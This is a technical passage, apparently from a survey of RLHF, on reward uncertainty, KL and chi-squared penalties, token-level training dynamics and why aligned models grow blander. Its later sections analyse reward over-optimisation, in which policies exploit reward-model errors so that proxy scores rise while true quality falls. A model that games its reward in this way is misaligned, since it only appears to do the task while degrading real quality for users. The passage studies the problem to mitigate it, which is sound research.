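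Ensembles also require extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as a reason to look for ways of estimating uncertainty that need less of both. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces these requirements by giving each reward function its own final layer on top of one shared network, and takes the minimum of their scores. Sharing more of the network may lead the reward functions to make more of the same errors.

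### Pessimism where comparisons are scarce

Instead of measuring disagreement, a pessimistic method can estimate how much evidence supports each score. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a simplified reward model in which the score is a weighted sum of known features. They rank policies by a lower confidence bound:

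θ̂ · (φ − v) − f × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ − v)‖

Here φ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, θ̂ contains the estimated weights, and v is a reference point. The matrix Σ records which feature differences appeared in the raters' comparisons, λ is a small constant, and f sets the confidence level. The subtracted term is large when φ differs from v in ways that rarely appeared in those comparisons.

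Zhu and colleagues recommend setting v to the most common feature vector in the data, which explicitly favours typical text. A policy whose responses have those features gets no deduction, but one whose responses differ from them in poorly tested directions gets a large deduction.

Zhu and colleagues also construct a case with four possible answers in which choosing the highest estimated score falls short of the best answer by at least 0.1 points on average, however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic method's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons. Choosing the highest estimated score involves no KL penalty, though, so the example does not show that ordinary RLHF would fail. The formula cannot be applied directly to a neural network, and they regard InstructGPT's penalties for moving away from the original model as a practical substitute.

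Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for that role. They add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio ρ = π(y)/π_ref(y) itself and not just with its logarithm. The two optima satisfy

KL alone: log ρ = (r − constant)/β

KL and chi-squared: ρ + log ρ = (r − constant)/β

If reward scores span one point and β is 0.1, a KL penalty alone allows a response to become up to about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model. Adding a chi-squared penalty limits the increase to a factor of about 11, up to a constant.

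Responses with equal scores still keep their reference odds, but an unusual answer gains much less probability from a higher score. Suppose the reference model gives a bland answer a probability of 0.20, a distinctive one 0.02, and everything else 0.78. The distinctive answer scores 1.5, the bland one 1.0 and the rest 0. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty alone gives the distinctive answer 94% and the bland one 6%. Adding the chi-squared term changes these to 17% and 82%. The combined penalty is stronger at the same β, so a developer would probably choose a smaller value. The two answers become equally likely at a β of about 0.02 with the combined penalty, compared with 0.22 under KL alone.

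Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed to match a good policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, not every policy the model could learn. But the best β depends on unknown quantities, and they prove that no such guarantee is possible for general preferences that a single score cannot represent. Pessimism also cannot replace missing information. According to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

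### Flattening high scores

Another way to add caution is to pass the score through a concave function, which rises more slowly as the score increases. One example is log σ(r − b), where r is the response's score and b is the score of a baseline response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the baseline. With b at 0, raising the score from 0 to 1 adds 0.38 to the transformed score, while going from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03.

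The transformation limits the influence of a few very high scores. In the earlier example, where 2% of the reference model's answers were brilliant, the bland share fell to almost zero at β = 0.1. With the transformed scores, 47% of answers are bland and 51% are brilliant. This is useful if the reward model has overrated the "brilliant" answers, but it limits excellent, unusual answers just as much.

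Applied to a single score, a concave function does nothing about uncertainty, because two answers with the same estimate remain tied. It penalises uncertainty only if the developer transforms each ensemble member's score before averaging. With the function −exp(−r/τ) and normally distributed scores, an uncertain answer is worth the same as a certain one that scores

mean − variance/(2τ)

This is the variance penalty with c = 1/(2τ), so it has the same weakness when the whole ensemble shares an error. The factor exp(r/β) in the exact optimum curves in the opposite direction, which is why independent errors increased the total weight of unfamiliar answers.

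### Training on the worst outcomes

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, replace the average reward with the average of the worst results:

J_q = average of R, given that R is in the lowest fraction q of outcomes

R is the score minus the KL penalty. Finance calls the average of R over the worst fraction q of responses "conditional value at risk". Training starts with whole batches of responses, so that the policy learns from successes, and then gradually discards the higher-scoring ones until only the worst fraction q remains.

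This objective can favour bland text even when distinctive text scores higher on average. Suppose a bland style always scores 0.5, while a distinctive style scores 2 half the time and −0.5 the other half. The distinctive style has the higher average, 0.75. But if q is 0.4, its value under this objective is −0.5, compared with 0.5 for the bland style, so the objective favours the bland style.

The experiments mainly used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The tasks were to continue film reviews positively and to continue other text without toxicity. On the most negative review openings, the risk-averse model's average sentiment score was −0.44, compared with −1.16 for standard RLHF. Risk-averse training also reduced toxicity on the worst prompts in both toxicity datasets. One review opening called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued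 by calling the acting fantastic, which satisfied the reward but contradicted the review.

The method treats the reward model's scores as correct. It guards against low scores but not unreliable ones, so it would not distinguish between the two answers with deviations of 0.1 and 0.8.

### Whether caution makes text blander

The claim that cautious scoring makes text blander is an inference from the formulas, because the experiments mostly measured something else. Coste and colleagues judged their methods mainly by gold reward. Eisenstein and colleagues found more lists and fewer numbers, which are signs of formulaic writing, but they found this when training on the ensemble's mean, which has no penalty for disagreement.

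Chaudhary and colleagues measured variety as the number of different word sequences in a text relative to its length. On film reviews, the score for single words was 0.887 under standard RLHF and 0.874 under risk-averse training, and the score for two-word sequences was 0.966 under both. Risk-averse training therefore did not make individual texts noticeably more repetitive. But the measure only covers variety within each text, so a model that gave the same reply to every request would still score highly if that reply repeated few words.

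## How the probabilities of single tokens change during training

A language model writes one token at a time, so training can make its text blander only by changing the probabilities of single tokens. The optimal distribution over whole responses determines the optimal token probabilities. Training approaches these in small steps, and the first steps can change a token's probability in the wrong direction.

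### The optimum for one token

Suppose the policy has written the text s and could continue with the token a. The optimal probability of a is the total probability, at the optimum, of all responses that begin with s and a, divided by the total for all responses that begin with s. Putting in the response-level formula gives

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × M(s, a) / M(s)

Here M(s, a) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's completions of the text after token a is added, and M(s) is the same average without fixing the next token. A token gains probability if its completions have a higher average than those of the alternatives. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same rule by working backwards from the last token, with the policy that generated the training samples in place of the reference policy.

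The quantity V = β log M is the "soft value" of an unfinished text, in points of score. In terms of V, the rule becomes

β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = V(s, a) − V(s)

A token that leaves the soft value unchanged therefore keeps its reference probability. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) shows that the changes in soft value over a whole response add up to r(y) − β log Z, so the rule divides the final score among the tokens. According to the same paper, the final score alone does not determine how to divide it. Soft values provide one division, but nobody can compute them exactly for a real model because they average over every possible completion.

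The token-level and response-level rules agree because the penalties for single tokens add up to the KL divergence for the whole response. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that this holds only if later tokens count as much as earlier ones.

The size of β determines how much weight the soft value gives to the best completions. According to *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025), the soft value equals the mean score of the reference model's completions when β is very large, and approaches the highest possible score as β approaches zero.

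### A safe token and a risky one

Suppose the next token is either safe or risky, and the reference model gives each a 50% chance. Every response after the safe token scores 0.5. After the risky token, the reference model is equally likely to write a response that scores 1.5 or one that scores −1.0, so the mean score is only 0.25.

| β | Soft value of the safe token | Soft value of the risky token | Optimal probability of the risky token |
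|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.43 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 60% |
| 3.04 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 49.5% |

The exact optimum favours the risky token when the penalty is weak and the safe token when it is strong. It can favour the risky token despite that token's lower mean score because the trained policy can also make a good ending more likely. At β = 1, the optimal policy raises the chance of the good ending from 50% to 92%, which brings the average score after the risky token to 1.31. Subtracting the penalty of 0.42 for changing the ending probabilities gives the soft value of 0.89.

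Under a strong penalty, the optimal policy favours the safe token only very slightly. In this example, the risky token's optimal probability does not fall below 49.5% at any β, because a penalty strong enough to stop the policy from improving the endings also keeps the first choice close to the reference. At the values of β that developers commonly use, the optimal policy strongly favours the risky token.

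This result depends on the good and bad endings being different texts that the reward model scores differently. If half the raters would give the same text 1.5 and the other half −1.0, a reward model that averaged their ratings would score it 0.25, and the policy could not choose later tokens that led to the good outcome and avoided the bad one. The optimal policy would then favour the safe token at every β, by 12 to 1 at β = 0.1.

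A method that ignores the policy's control over later tokens is just as cautious when the endings differ. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) kept the language model frozen and trained a second model to predict the final score from an unfinished response. Their rule multiplies each token's reference probability by exp(mean score/β), where the mean is over endings written by the reference model. In the example, this rule favours the safe token by 12 to 1 at β = 0.1, while the exact optimum favours the risky one by 11,000 to 1. They acknowledge that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the whole-response objective.

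### Why the first steps favour the safe token

Policy-gradient training, the usual method, samples responses from the current policy and makes the tokens in above-average responses more likely. It does this by adjusting logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the size of a step for a simplified policy with a separate logit for every token in every context:

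change in the logit of a = η × π(a | s) × A(s, a)

The learning rate η sets the overall step size. The advantage A(s, a) is the mean score after choosing a, minus the mean score over all the policy's choices at that point.

The KL divergence starts at zero, its minimum, where a small step in any direction barely changes it, so the penalty has no effect on the first step. At that point the policy still produces good and bad endings equally often, which gives the safe token an advantage of 0.125 and the risky token an advantage of −0.125. The first step therefore lowers the risky token's probability at every β.

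The drop in the risky token's probability can be brief, because training improves the endings that follow it while also adjusting the first token. The risky token becomes the better choice once more than 60% of its endings are good. With exact gradients, no KL penalty and only one further choice deciding the ending, the risky token's probability falls only from 50% to about 49% before it starts to recover.

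The risky token's probability falls further if a good ending depends on many later choices that improve slowly. If the endings did not improve at all, the policy would settle at the odds given by Mudgal and colleagues' rule, which at β = 0.05 give the risky token a probability of 0.7%. With eight sampled responses per prompt, the token would appear in only about one batch in 19, and the policy can learn to write better endings for it only from the samples that contain it. The policy could then keep favouring the safe token for a long time, even though the exact optimum gives almost all the probability to the risky one. A weak penalty raises the risky token's probability at the optimum, but it also lets the policy move further towards the safe token first.

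### How a small lead grows

The factor π(a | s) in the step size gives common choices an advantage of their own. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* applies the same formula to whole outcomes. With p as an outcome's current probability and a as its advantage, the log-odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

An outcome that the policy produces ten times as often contributes to ten times as many updates. In the earlier example, the reference model gives a bland answer a probability of 20% and a distinctive one 2%, and the remaining 78% goes to worse responses that score one point lower. Both good answers have an advantage of 0.78, but the bland one's logit initially rises ten times as fast.

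The odds between the two good answers therefore do not stay at 10 to 1, as they would at the KL-penalised optimum. If each of the three categories is treated as one outcome and training has no penalty, the bland answer is about 170 times as likely as the distinctive one by the time the inferior responses have fallen to 1%. This may explain why, in an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, a model asked for 1 or 2 nearly always settled on one of them, usually the one it had originally favoured.

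A distinctive answer can at first become less likely relative to a bland one, even if it is better. If the distinctive answer has probability 0.02 and scores 2, the bland one has probability 0.2 and scores 1, and everything else scores 0, the average score is 0.24. The bland answer's logit then rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.76, or 0.15, and the distinctive one's at 0.02 × 1.76, or 0.035. Training with the exact gradient would eventually reverse this, because only the distinctive answer scores above 1. If training uses only a few samples, the model may stop producing the distinctive answer before then.

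According to the paper's abstract, the log-odds change linearly with the difference in reward. In the theorem, the rate also depends on the current probabilities, which keep changing. The paper also argues that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal, but this requires some other outcome to score lower, as the inferior responses do here. If every outcome has the same score, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change.

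The paper states that the equation holds with or without KL regularisation, but its proof has no KL term. A KL penalty lowers the advantage of outcomes that have become more likely than under the reference model and raises the advantage of those that have become less likely. This opposes the drift towards one answer. However, the resulting step is again multiplied by the outcome's current probability, so the penalty has the least effect on an answer that has almost disappeared.

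An outcome can also start out more probable because there are more ways to reach it. In one of the paper's experiments, a policy moved across a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. It reached both early in training, but eventually went to the first nearly 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus. Something similar could happen in text if a familiar answer has many more acceptable wordings than an unusual one.

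### When entropy falls

Cui and colleagues use the step formula to work out when training makes a policy's choices less evenly spread. For a small step in a given context,

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log π(a | s), π(a | s) A(s, a))

where the covariance is over the policy's own choices. Entropy falls when tokens that are already likely also have high advantages. Rewarding a rare token has the opposite effect.

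In the coffee joke, "file", "go" and "break" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first step lowers entropy by about 0.062η if only "file" earns a point, but raises it by about 0.032η if only "break" does. The algorithm and reward size are the same in both cases, so the effect on variety depends on which token the reward model scores highest.

A reward model with a typicality bias makes the covariance positive from the first step. Suppose all responses are equally useful and the score adds α times the response's log-probability. In natural policy gradient, a variant of the algorithm whose formula omits the factor π, the covariance is α times the variance of the log-probabilities, which is positive whenever α is positive and some responses are more likely than others.

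Cui and colleagues measured entropy while training 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance. In a separate run, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was smaller for harder prompts, where the model's most likely answers were less reliably correct.

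A few tokens had an outsized effect. In the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance had an average covariance of 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens. *UloRL* (2025) also traces the loss of entropy to particular tokens. When its training excluded tokens that the model already predicted with high probability in successful responses, entropy rose instead of falling.

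These experiments support the direction of the effect more than its size. Cui and colleagues rewarded answers that a program could check and, by default, used no penalty for moving away from the reference. When they added one, entropy stabilised but performance got worse. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that Cui and colleagues' estimate of entropy change is distorted because it treats different contexts as equivalent. They also reported a tight relationship between entropy and performance, but *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that entropy is an unreliable guide to performance on most benchmarks.

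Falling entropy also makes text blander only when the likely tokens that gain probability are themselves conventional.

### Slow learning from near-ties

If the reward model scores all of a policy's likely responses about equally, the advantages are small and the policy moves slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores across responses sampled from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

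(average reward variance across the training prompts)^(−1/3)

A low variance was already known to produce a small gradient. The new step in the proof is that the gradient cannot grow quickly afterwards, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too.

Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are bland and score 0.5, while the rest are distinctive and score 0, so the reward variance is 0.06. If disagreement among raters shrinks the gap between the scores to 0.05 on every prompt, the variance falls to 0.0006 and the theorem's minimum training time grows 4.6-fold. The actual delay can be longer. In the simplified policy described above, the first steps would be a tenth as large.

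Early stopping is therefore a second reason that near-ties preserve the reference policy's habits. At a small β, the exact optimum can turn a slight preference into a near-certainty, but a training run that stops early may never get that far. When raters disagree on a prompt, the odds between a bland and a distinctive answer could stay where they started because the policy has barely moved. This limits any increase in blandness as well as any increase in variety.

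Training can also be slow with a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly, because the scores can be in the right order but very close together. Razin and colleagues prove that a much less accurate reward model can raise true quality faster. The variance of the scores also depends on the policy, since a reward model that gives clearly different scores to one language model's responses may give almost identical scores to another's.

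GRPO complicates the argument about near-ties. To calculate each response's advantage, it subtracts the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt from that response's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Eight scores spread over 0.01 points therefore produce the same advantages as eight scores with the same pattern spread over a whole point. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory held in experiments with standard algorithms, including GRPO. Even so, when the responses are about equally good, dividing by the standard deviation could turn small errors in the scores into full-sized updates.

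### How the penalty reaches a token

The gradient also depends on how the algorithm estimates the KL divergence. Shah and colleagues compared K1, the log-ratio that InstructGPT's algorithm subtracted from the reward, with K3, the estimate that GRPO puts in the loss. With ρ as the reference's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's, the estimates for one token are

K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

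Both average to the correct divergence over the policy's own samples. Many developers prefer K3 because it varies less from sample to sample.

An estimate of the KL divergence can have the right average but give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy's parameters changes both the estimate for each sample and the chance of drawing that sample. Putting the estimate in the loss function captures only the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward captures only the second. For K1, the first effect averages zero, so K1 gives the right gradient in the reward but not in the loss, whereas for K3 both effects are needed.

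| Estimate and position | Average gradient | Training on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The intended penalty | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β tested |
| K3 in the loss, as in GRPO | A forward KL penalty at each token | Stable |

When a token has become rare during training, GRPO's version of the KL penalty can raise its logit much faster than the intended penalty does. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and training has changed them to 0.999 and 0.001. The intended penalty raises the rarer token's logit at a rate of about 0.0055β. GRPO's version raises it at 0.199β, about 36 times as fast, because its gradient depends on the difference between the two models' probabilities and is not multiplied by the token's current probability.

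In practice, this stronger pull is erratic. The policy samples the rarer token only once in 1,000 attempts, and most updates contain no such sample. When one does, GRPO gives the sample a weight of 200. The correction also applies only in contexts that the policy still reaches. If training has eliminated an unusual opening, GRPO's penalty does not preserve the variety of the sentences that would have followed it.

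Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss. K1 in the reward follows the intended objective more faithfully, and it gave the policy lower entropy, meaning that its token choices were less varied. It also gave more accurate answers. At β = 0.05, the average relative gain in accuracy over K3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions unlike the training data. These problems had checkable answers, so the comparison may come out differently for jokes or stories.

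A heavier KL penalty does not necessarily restore tokens that the policy has almost stopped producing. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) continued training a mathematics model for 100 steps at several values of the penalty weight β. Raising β sharply reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL, which rises when the policy gives very low probability to tokens the reference model would produce, fell much more slowly.

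### Which tokens change

Under the exact optimum, a token's probability changes only if choosing it alters the soft value. Most tokens have little influence on the final score, because earlier choices have already settled the kind of answer or because grammar leaves few alternatives. The largest changes should therefore occur at the few tokens that can redirect the rest of the response, which are likely to be found at its opening.

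*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured how training on mathematics changed models' next-token probabilities. The researchers compared the trained and original models at every position in responses written by the trained model. The probabilities had almost no change at more than 83% of positions under DAPO, a training method with no KL penalty, and at over 98% under SimpleRL, a more constrained method. The average change was largest at the start of the response, smaller in the middle and slightly larger again near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops.

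Even at positions where the probabilities changed substantially, training mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible. The trained model's top choice was among the original model's three most likely tokens more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. The size of the change depended more on the context than on which token appeared. For example, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at positions with large changes, but it occurred mostly at positions with very little change.

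To test whether these few changes mattered, the researchers let the original model write solutions and inserted the SimpleRL model's choices where the two models differed most. Replacing fewer than 4% of tokens, about 38 per response, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model. In the reverse experiment, inserting about 29 tokens from the original model erased the trained model's gains. Many of the substitutes looked interchangeable to a human reader, so even a small preference for one ordinary word over another can have a large effect on a response.

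In the same study, supervised fine-tuning changed probabilities more widely, throughout the response, although the largest changes were again near the start. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found a similar result using a method from Lin and colleagues (2024), which checks how highly the original model ranks each token the trained model chooses. Supervised fine-tuning produced more tokens outside the original model's top three than GRPO did, and many of them were formatting or descriptive words. Some of the familiar style of chat models may therefore appear before any training against a reward model.

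*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) provides a measure for chat models called the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token. It gives the effective number of choices at each step. The three tokens in the coffee joke have a branching factor of 2.8 under the reference probabilities and 2.2 under the trained probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Differences compound over a response, so halving the branching factor for ten tokens divides the effective number of ten-token continuations by about 1,000.

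On tasks that included news and story writing, aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 typically had a branching factor two to five times smaller than the base versions. At the start of a response the reduction could be much larger, for example from 12 to 1.2, which leaves hardly any choice about how to begin. The measurements exclude the least likely tokens at each step, so they describe only typical output. The aligned models had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward model or the KL penalty.

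The branching factor usually falls as a response gets longer, in both base and aligned models, because each token narrows what can sensibly follow. Yang and colleagues suggest that alignment steers the model towards stylistic openings such as "Sure", after which the base model's own continuations are already predictable. When they gave base models a short opening in the style of an aligned model, the branching factor dropped quickly without further training. A policy that learns to prefer a conventional opening can therefore become more predictable throughout the response, even if training leaves most of the later token probabilities unchanged.

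## Reward over-optimisation and the errors a KL penalty lets through

Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert considers over-optimisation unavoidable when the reward comes from a learned model. The KL penalty is the usual defence, but it limits the effect of some errors in the score much more than others, and it does little about those that make text bland.

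### The rise and fall of gold reward

Tracking over-optimisation takes more judgements of quality than researchers can afford to buy from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one built for InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then used these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A proxy learns from the gold model's preferences as an ordinary reward model learns from those of human raters, but researchers can look up the gold score of any response.

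They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N sampling. They compared the gold reward with d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: gold reward = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Gold reward rises faster at first when a is larger and starts to fall earlier when b is larger. Under the best-of-N formula, gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to its starting level when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

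Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results with up to 1,000 samples per prompt (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). Gold reward was higher when the proxy reward model was larger or trained on more comparisons. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

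Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline, because it would shrink the gain in gold reward without reversing it. If the noise had the same variance as the gold reward, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold reward on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. A proxy could keep rewarding caution or polish in the same way.

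### A penalty that works like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, then repeated it with penalties of several sizes. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence the gold reward was the same with or without it, so stopping the unpenalised run early would have worked as well. The penalty also raised the proxy's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between apparent and actual quality.

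The formula for the exact optimum suggests why, since the optimal policy has the highest expected proxy score of any policy with the same KL divergence. A penalty that brings training closer to this optimum should therefore raise the proxy score per nat of KL divergence. It need not raise the gold reward, which does not appear in the objective.

Gao and colleagues found that a higher KL penalty did not reduce over-optimisation at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce it. In a later test on summarisation, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared several values of β with a method that suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable. Raising β kept the policy closer to the reference, but the selective method reached the highest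 peak in gold reward. The paper attributes this to the penalty controlling how far the policy moves but not in which direction. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a faulty score without correcting the score.

The decline in quality also appears on a task where a program can check answers exactly. In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to combine three or four numbers into a target by arithmetic. Accuracy kept improving when the program supplied the reward, but with a learned reward model it rose for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level. Those runs had no KL penalty. They report that a strong penalty held back learning and a weak one let performance drop.

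### The same curve without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known direct alignment method, fits an implicit score, β log(π/π_ref), to the comparisons instead of using a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. Instead of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

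The win rate again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak constraint often performed best after only a quarter of the training data. IPO over-optimised less than the other two methods, and the smallest model over-optimised most. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as that formula, so the results support a rise and fall in win rate but don't establish the exact shape of the curve.

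Rafailov and colleagues tested how well a response's length alone predicted its implicit score. Length predicted the score better in smaller models and in models held closer to the reference. The researchers suggest that a policy relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or a tight limit on KL divergence. If so, a stronger penalty could make training rely more on surface traits, even as it limits the overall change. The experiment measured only length, however, and signs of blandness such as vagueness or stock phrasing might behave differently.

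Direct methods have a further weakness when raters disagree. Suppose one rater prefers response A to response B, a second prefers B to A, and the reference model gives the two equal probability. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability, whether that is 50% each or almost zero each. The policy can therefore, without increasing the loss, move nearly all its probability to a third response that nobody compared, which could be bland, excellent or nonsensical.

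### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not describe the relationship cleanly. Aouad and colleagues derive a relationship from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The best of N draws then exceeds the average by roughly s√(2 log N).

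Two things limit how many responses a policy can effectively choose among. A KL budget of K nats allows a choice from about e^K responses. A dataset of M comparisons mentions at most 2M responses, and carries no information about the rest. The tighter limit determines the largest possible gain in true reward:

gain ≤ s √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that no training method can exceed this bound, and they construct a case that comes within a constant factor of it. Up to constants, the gain scales as √min(log M, K).

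Performance improves slowly under this law. Raising the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%. Doubling the gain requires four times the KL budget and M⁴ comparisons instead of M. A developer should let the KL budget, K, grow with log M, since a smaller budget leaves information unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from the reference model. They used the proxy's scores either to pick the best of N responses or to reweight the responses by the exponential formula for the KL-penalised optimum. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any strength of optimisation.

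| Predicted growth of peak gold reward | Share of variation explained (smallest proxy, best-of-N, noise-free labels) |
|---|---|
| √log M | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

These results show that returns diminish steeply, but they only weakly favour √log M over log M. For the smallest proxy, the two fit about equally well, and log M did slightly better when the labels were noisy. With larger proxies and noise-free labels, √log M predicted significantly better. The law describes only the height of the peak, not the fall beyond it.

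### When large errors are cheap

Whether a KL penalty can contain a reward model's errors depends partly on how rare the largest errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true quality plus an error. It defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and as light-tailed otherwise.

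Suppose a policy raises its average score by producing responses that the reward model overrates by more than x points. To gain about one point, it must produce them with probability about 1/x. The table gives the KL divergence this requires when the reference model's probability of producing such responses is x⁻³ (a heavy tail) and when it is e^(−x) (a light tail).

| Error exceeds | New probability | Heavy tail | Light tail |
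|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10% | 0.37 nats | 0.67 nats |
| 100 points | 1% | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 10,000 points | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 1.00 nats |

When the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, raising the average score by a point takes less KL divergence if the policy exploits a larger error, because it needs to produce that error so rarely. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can then achieve an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true quality. When the tail is light, the KL divergence needed to gain a point does not fall towards zero. If the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows indefinitely as the KL penalty weight β shrinks.

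Real reward models looked light-tailed in tests. Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave roughly normally distributed scores to text written by a Llama 2 chat model. A search for high-scoring strings found one that scored about 1.9 points above the Llama model's average, but its log-probability under that model was about −1,340. Producing that string 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 points but would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 1.3 points at β = 0.1.

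Light tails alone therefore do not explain why gold reward falls in experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on quality. In one of their counterexamples, true quality is normally distributed, and the scores contain errors only for responses within one standard deviation of average quality. These errors average zero. Selecting for ever higher scores then favours middling responses that are overrated, and average quality never rises by more than one standard deviation. Moderate errors can thus keep a policy's output mediocre if they are concentrated in text of that quality.

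### The KL price of an error

The KL divergence puts a price on every change in what a policy writes. To raise the share of some kind of response from q to p, the policy must diverge from the reference by at least

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The KL penalty is exactly this if the relative probabilities within each group stay the same. The table gives the penalty for four changes, and how much higher such responses must score than all others for the new share to be optimal at β = 0.1. The last column converts that difference in score into a win rate under the Bradley–Terry model.

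| Change | KL price | Score lead required | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague answers, from 60% to 80% | 0.09 nats | 0.10 | 52% |
| A stock opening, from 5% to 50% | 0.83 nats | 0.29 | 57% |
| A rare style, from 0.01% to 50% | 3.9 nats | 0.92 | 72% |
| A strange string, from e⁻⁵⁰ to 50% | 24 nats | 5.0 | 99.3% |

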